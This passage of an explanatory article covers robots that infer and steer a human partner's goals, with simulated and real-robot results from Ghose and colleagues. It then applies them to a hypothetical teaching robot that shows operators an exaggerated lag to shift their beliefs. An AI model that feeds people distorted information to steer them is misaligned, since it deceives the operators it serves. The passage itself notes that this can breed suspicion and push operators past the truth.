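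Ghose and colleagues tried this on all 870 ways to start one of 30 recipes and switch to another. Their simulated partners kept to one recipe, switched once, or switched and made mistakes on 10% of their steps. Whenever partners switched, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner than a robot that updated probabilities from a short history of actions, and it and its partner wasted fewer steps.

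In a test with a real robot arm, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the comparison method didn't detect it until the last step. This was a single demonstration with a partner who knew the system, so it shows only that the method can run on a real robot.

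The robot needs the full list of recipes in advance. If its partner invented a new dish, the alarm might well go off, but the robot would then pick whichever known recipe best matched some of the steps. The method detects a change in the person's goal, but not a new way of changing goals. A teaching robot could use the same test by keeping a few candidate learning rules and checking whether even the best of them predicts the operator's next push to within normal variation. If none did, adjusting the learning rate would not be enough.

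### Creating a revealing situation

Waiting for someone to do something informative can take a long time. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, steer people towards what they call critical decision points, where people with different goals would act differently. They score each situation by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals,

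M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next action if they have goal i, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. The planner weighs this score against progress on the task.

In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, where a meal took 18.7 steps on average, the pair needed 0.70 extra steps with the new method. With a robot that chose actions to reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible, they needed 7.02, largely because it committed to specific ingredients too early. With a robot that inferred the goal without steering the person, they needed 11.0. When the new method ignored past actions, they needed 9.46, so most of its benefit depended on remembering what the partner had already done.

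The researchers also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker shows itself to make the hider flee towards a junction, then keeps out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In tests with small wheeled robots, one of them driven by a researcher, the seeker took 27 time steps on average. Random search took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing the hider took 24 longer.

These results depend on people keeping one goal, making no mistakes and following a strategy already on the robot's list. The method quickly identifies which listed strategy a person is following, but Ghose and colleagues leave changing goals to future work.

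The same idea could help a teaching robot decide which lag to show. The table gives the beliefs of four of the earlier operators after one observation.

| Operator | Shown a lag of 1 | Shown a lag of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closes 20% of the gap | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Closes 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Closes 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Closes 20%, discounts exaggeration | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The differences between all pairs add up to 0.9 for a lag of 1 and 2.0 for a lag of 2, so a robot using such a score would show 2. If the operator's belief then comes to 0.2, they could be a slow learner or a suspicious one. Showing 2 again would hardly separate the two, since a slow learner's belief would come to 0.38 and a suspicious one's to 0.36. Showing the true lag would separate them better, with beliefs of 0.28 and 0.36. A robot that mistakes a suspicious operator for a slow one will exaggerate more, which may make the operator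 even more suspicious.

A list of rules helps only if it includes roughly the right one. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), the list is a set of "level-k" policies, where a higher level means reasoning further ahead about what the other side will do, and a robot infers which mixture of them its partner is using. The robot didn't know the mixture in advance, but the three simulated partners were built from the same policies it had learned, and it knew their objective. It would still have modeled a partner who reasoned in some other way as a mixture of these policies.

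A teaching robot that runs out of candidates can always stop exaggerating and show the true lag. This is slow, and the operator who ignores small gaps would still stall. But it would not push any of the five operators past the truth, and the fast learner whom the original plan had taken to 1.57 would be back at 1.12 after three observations.
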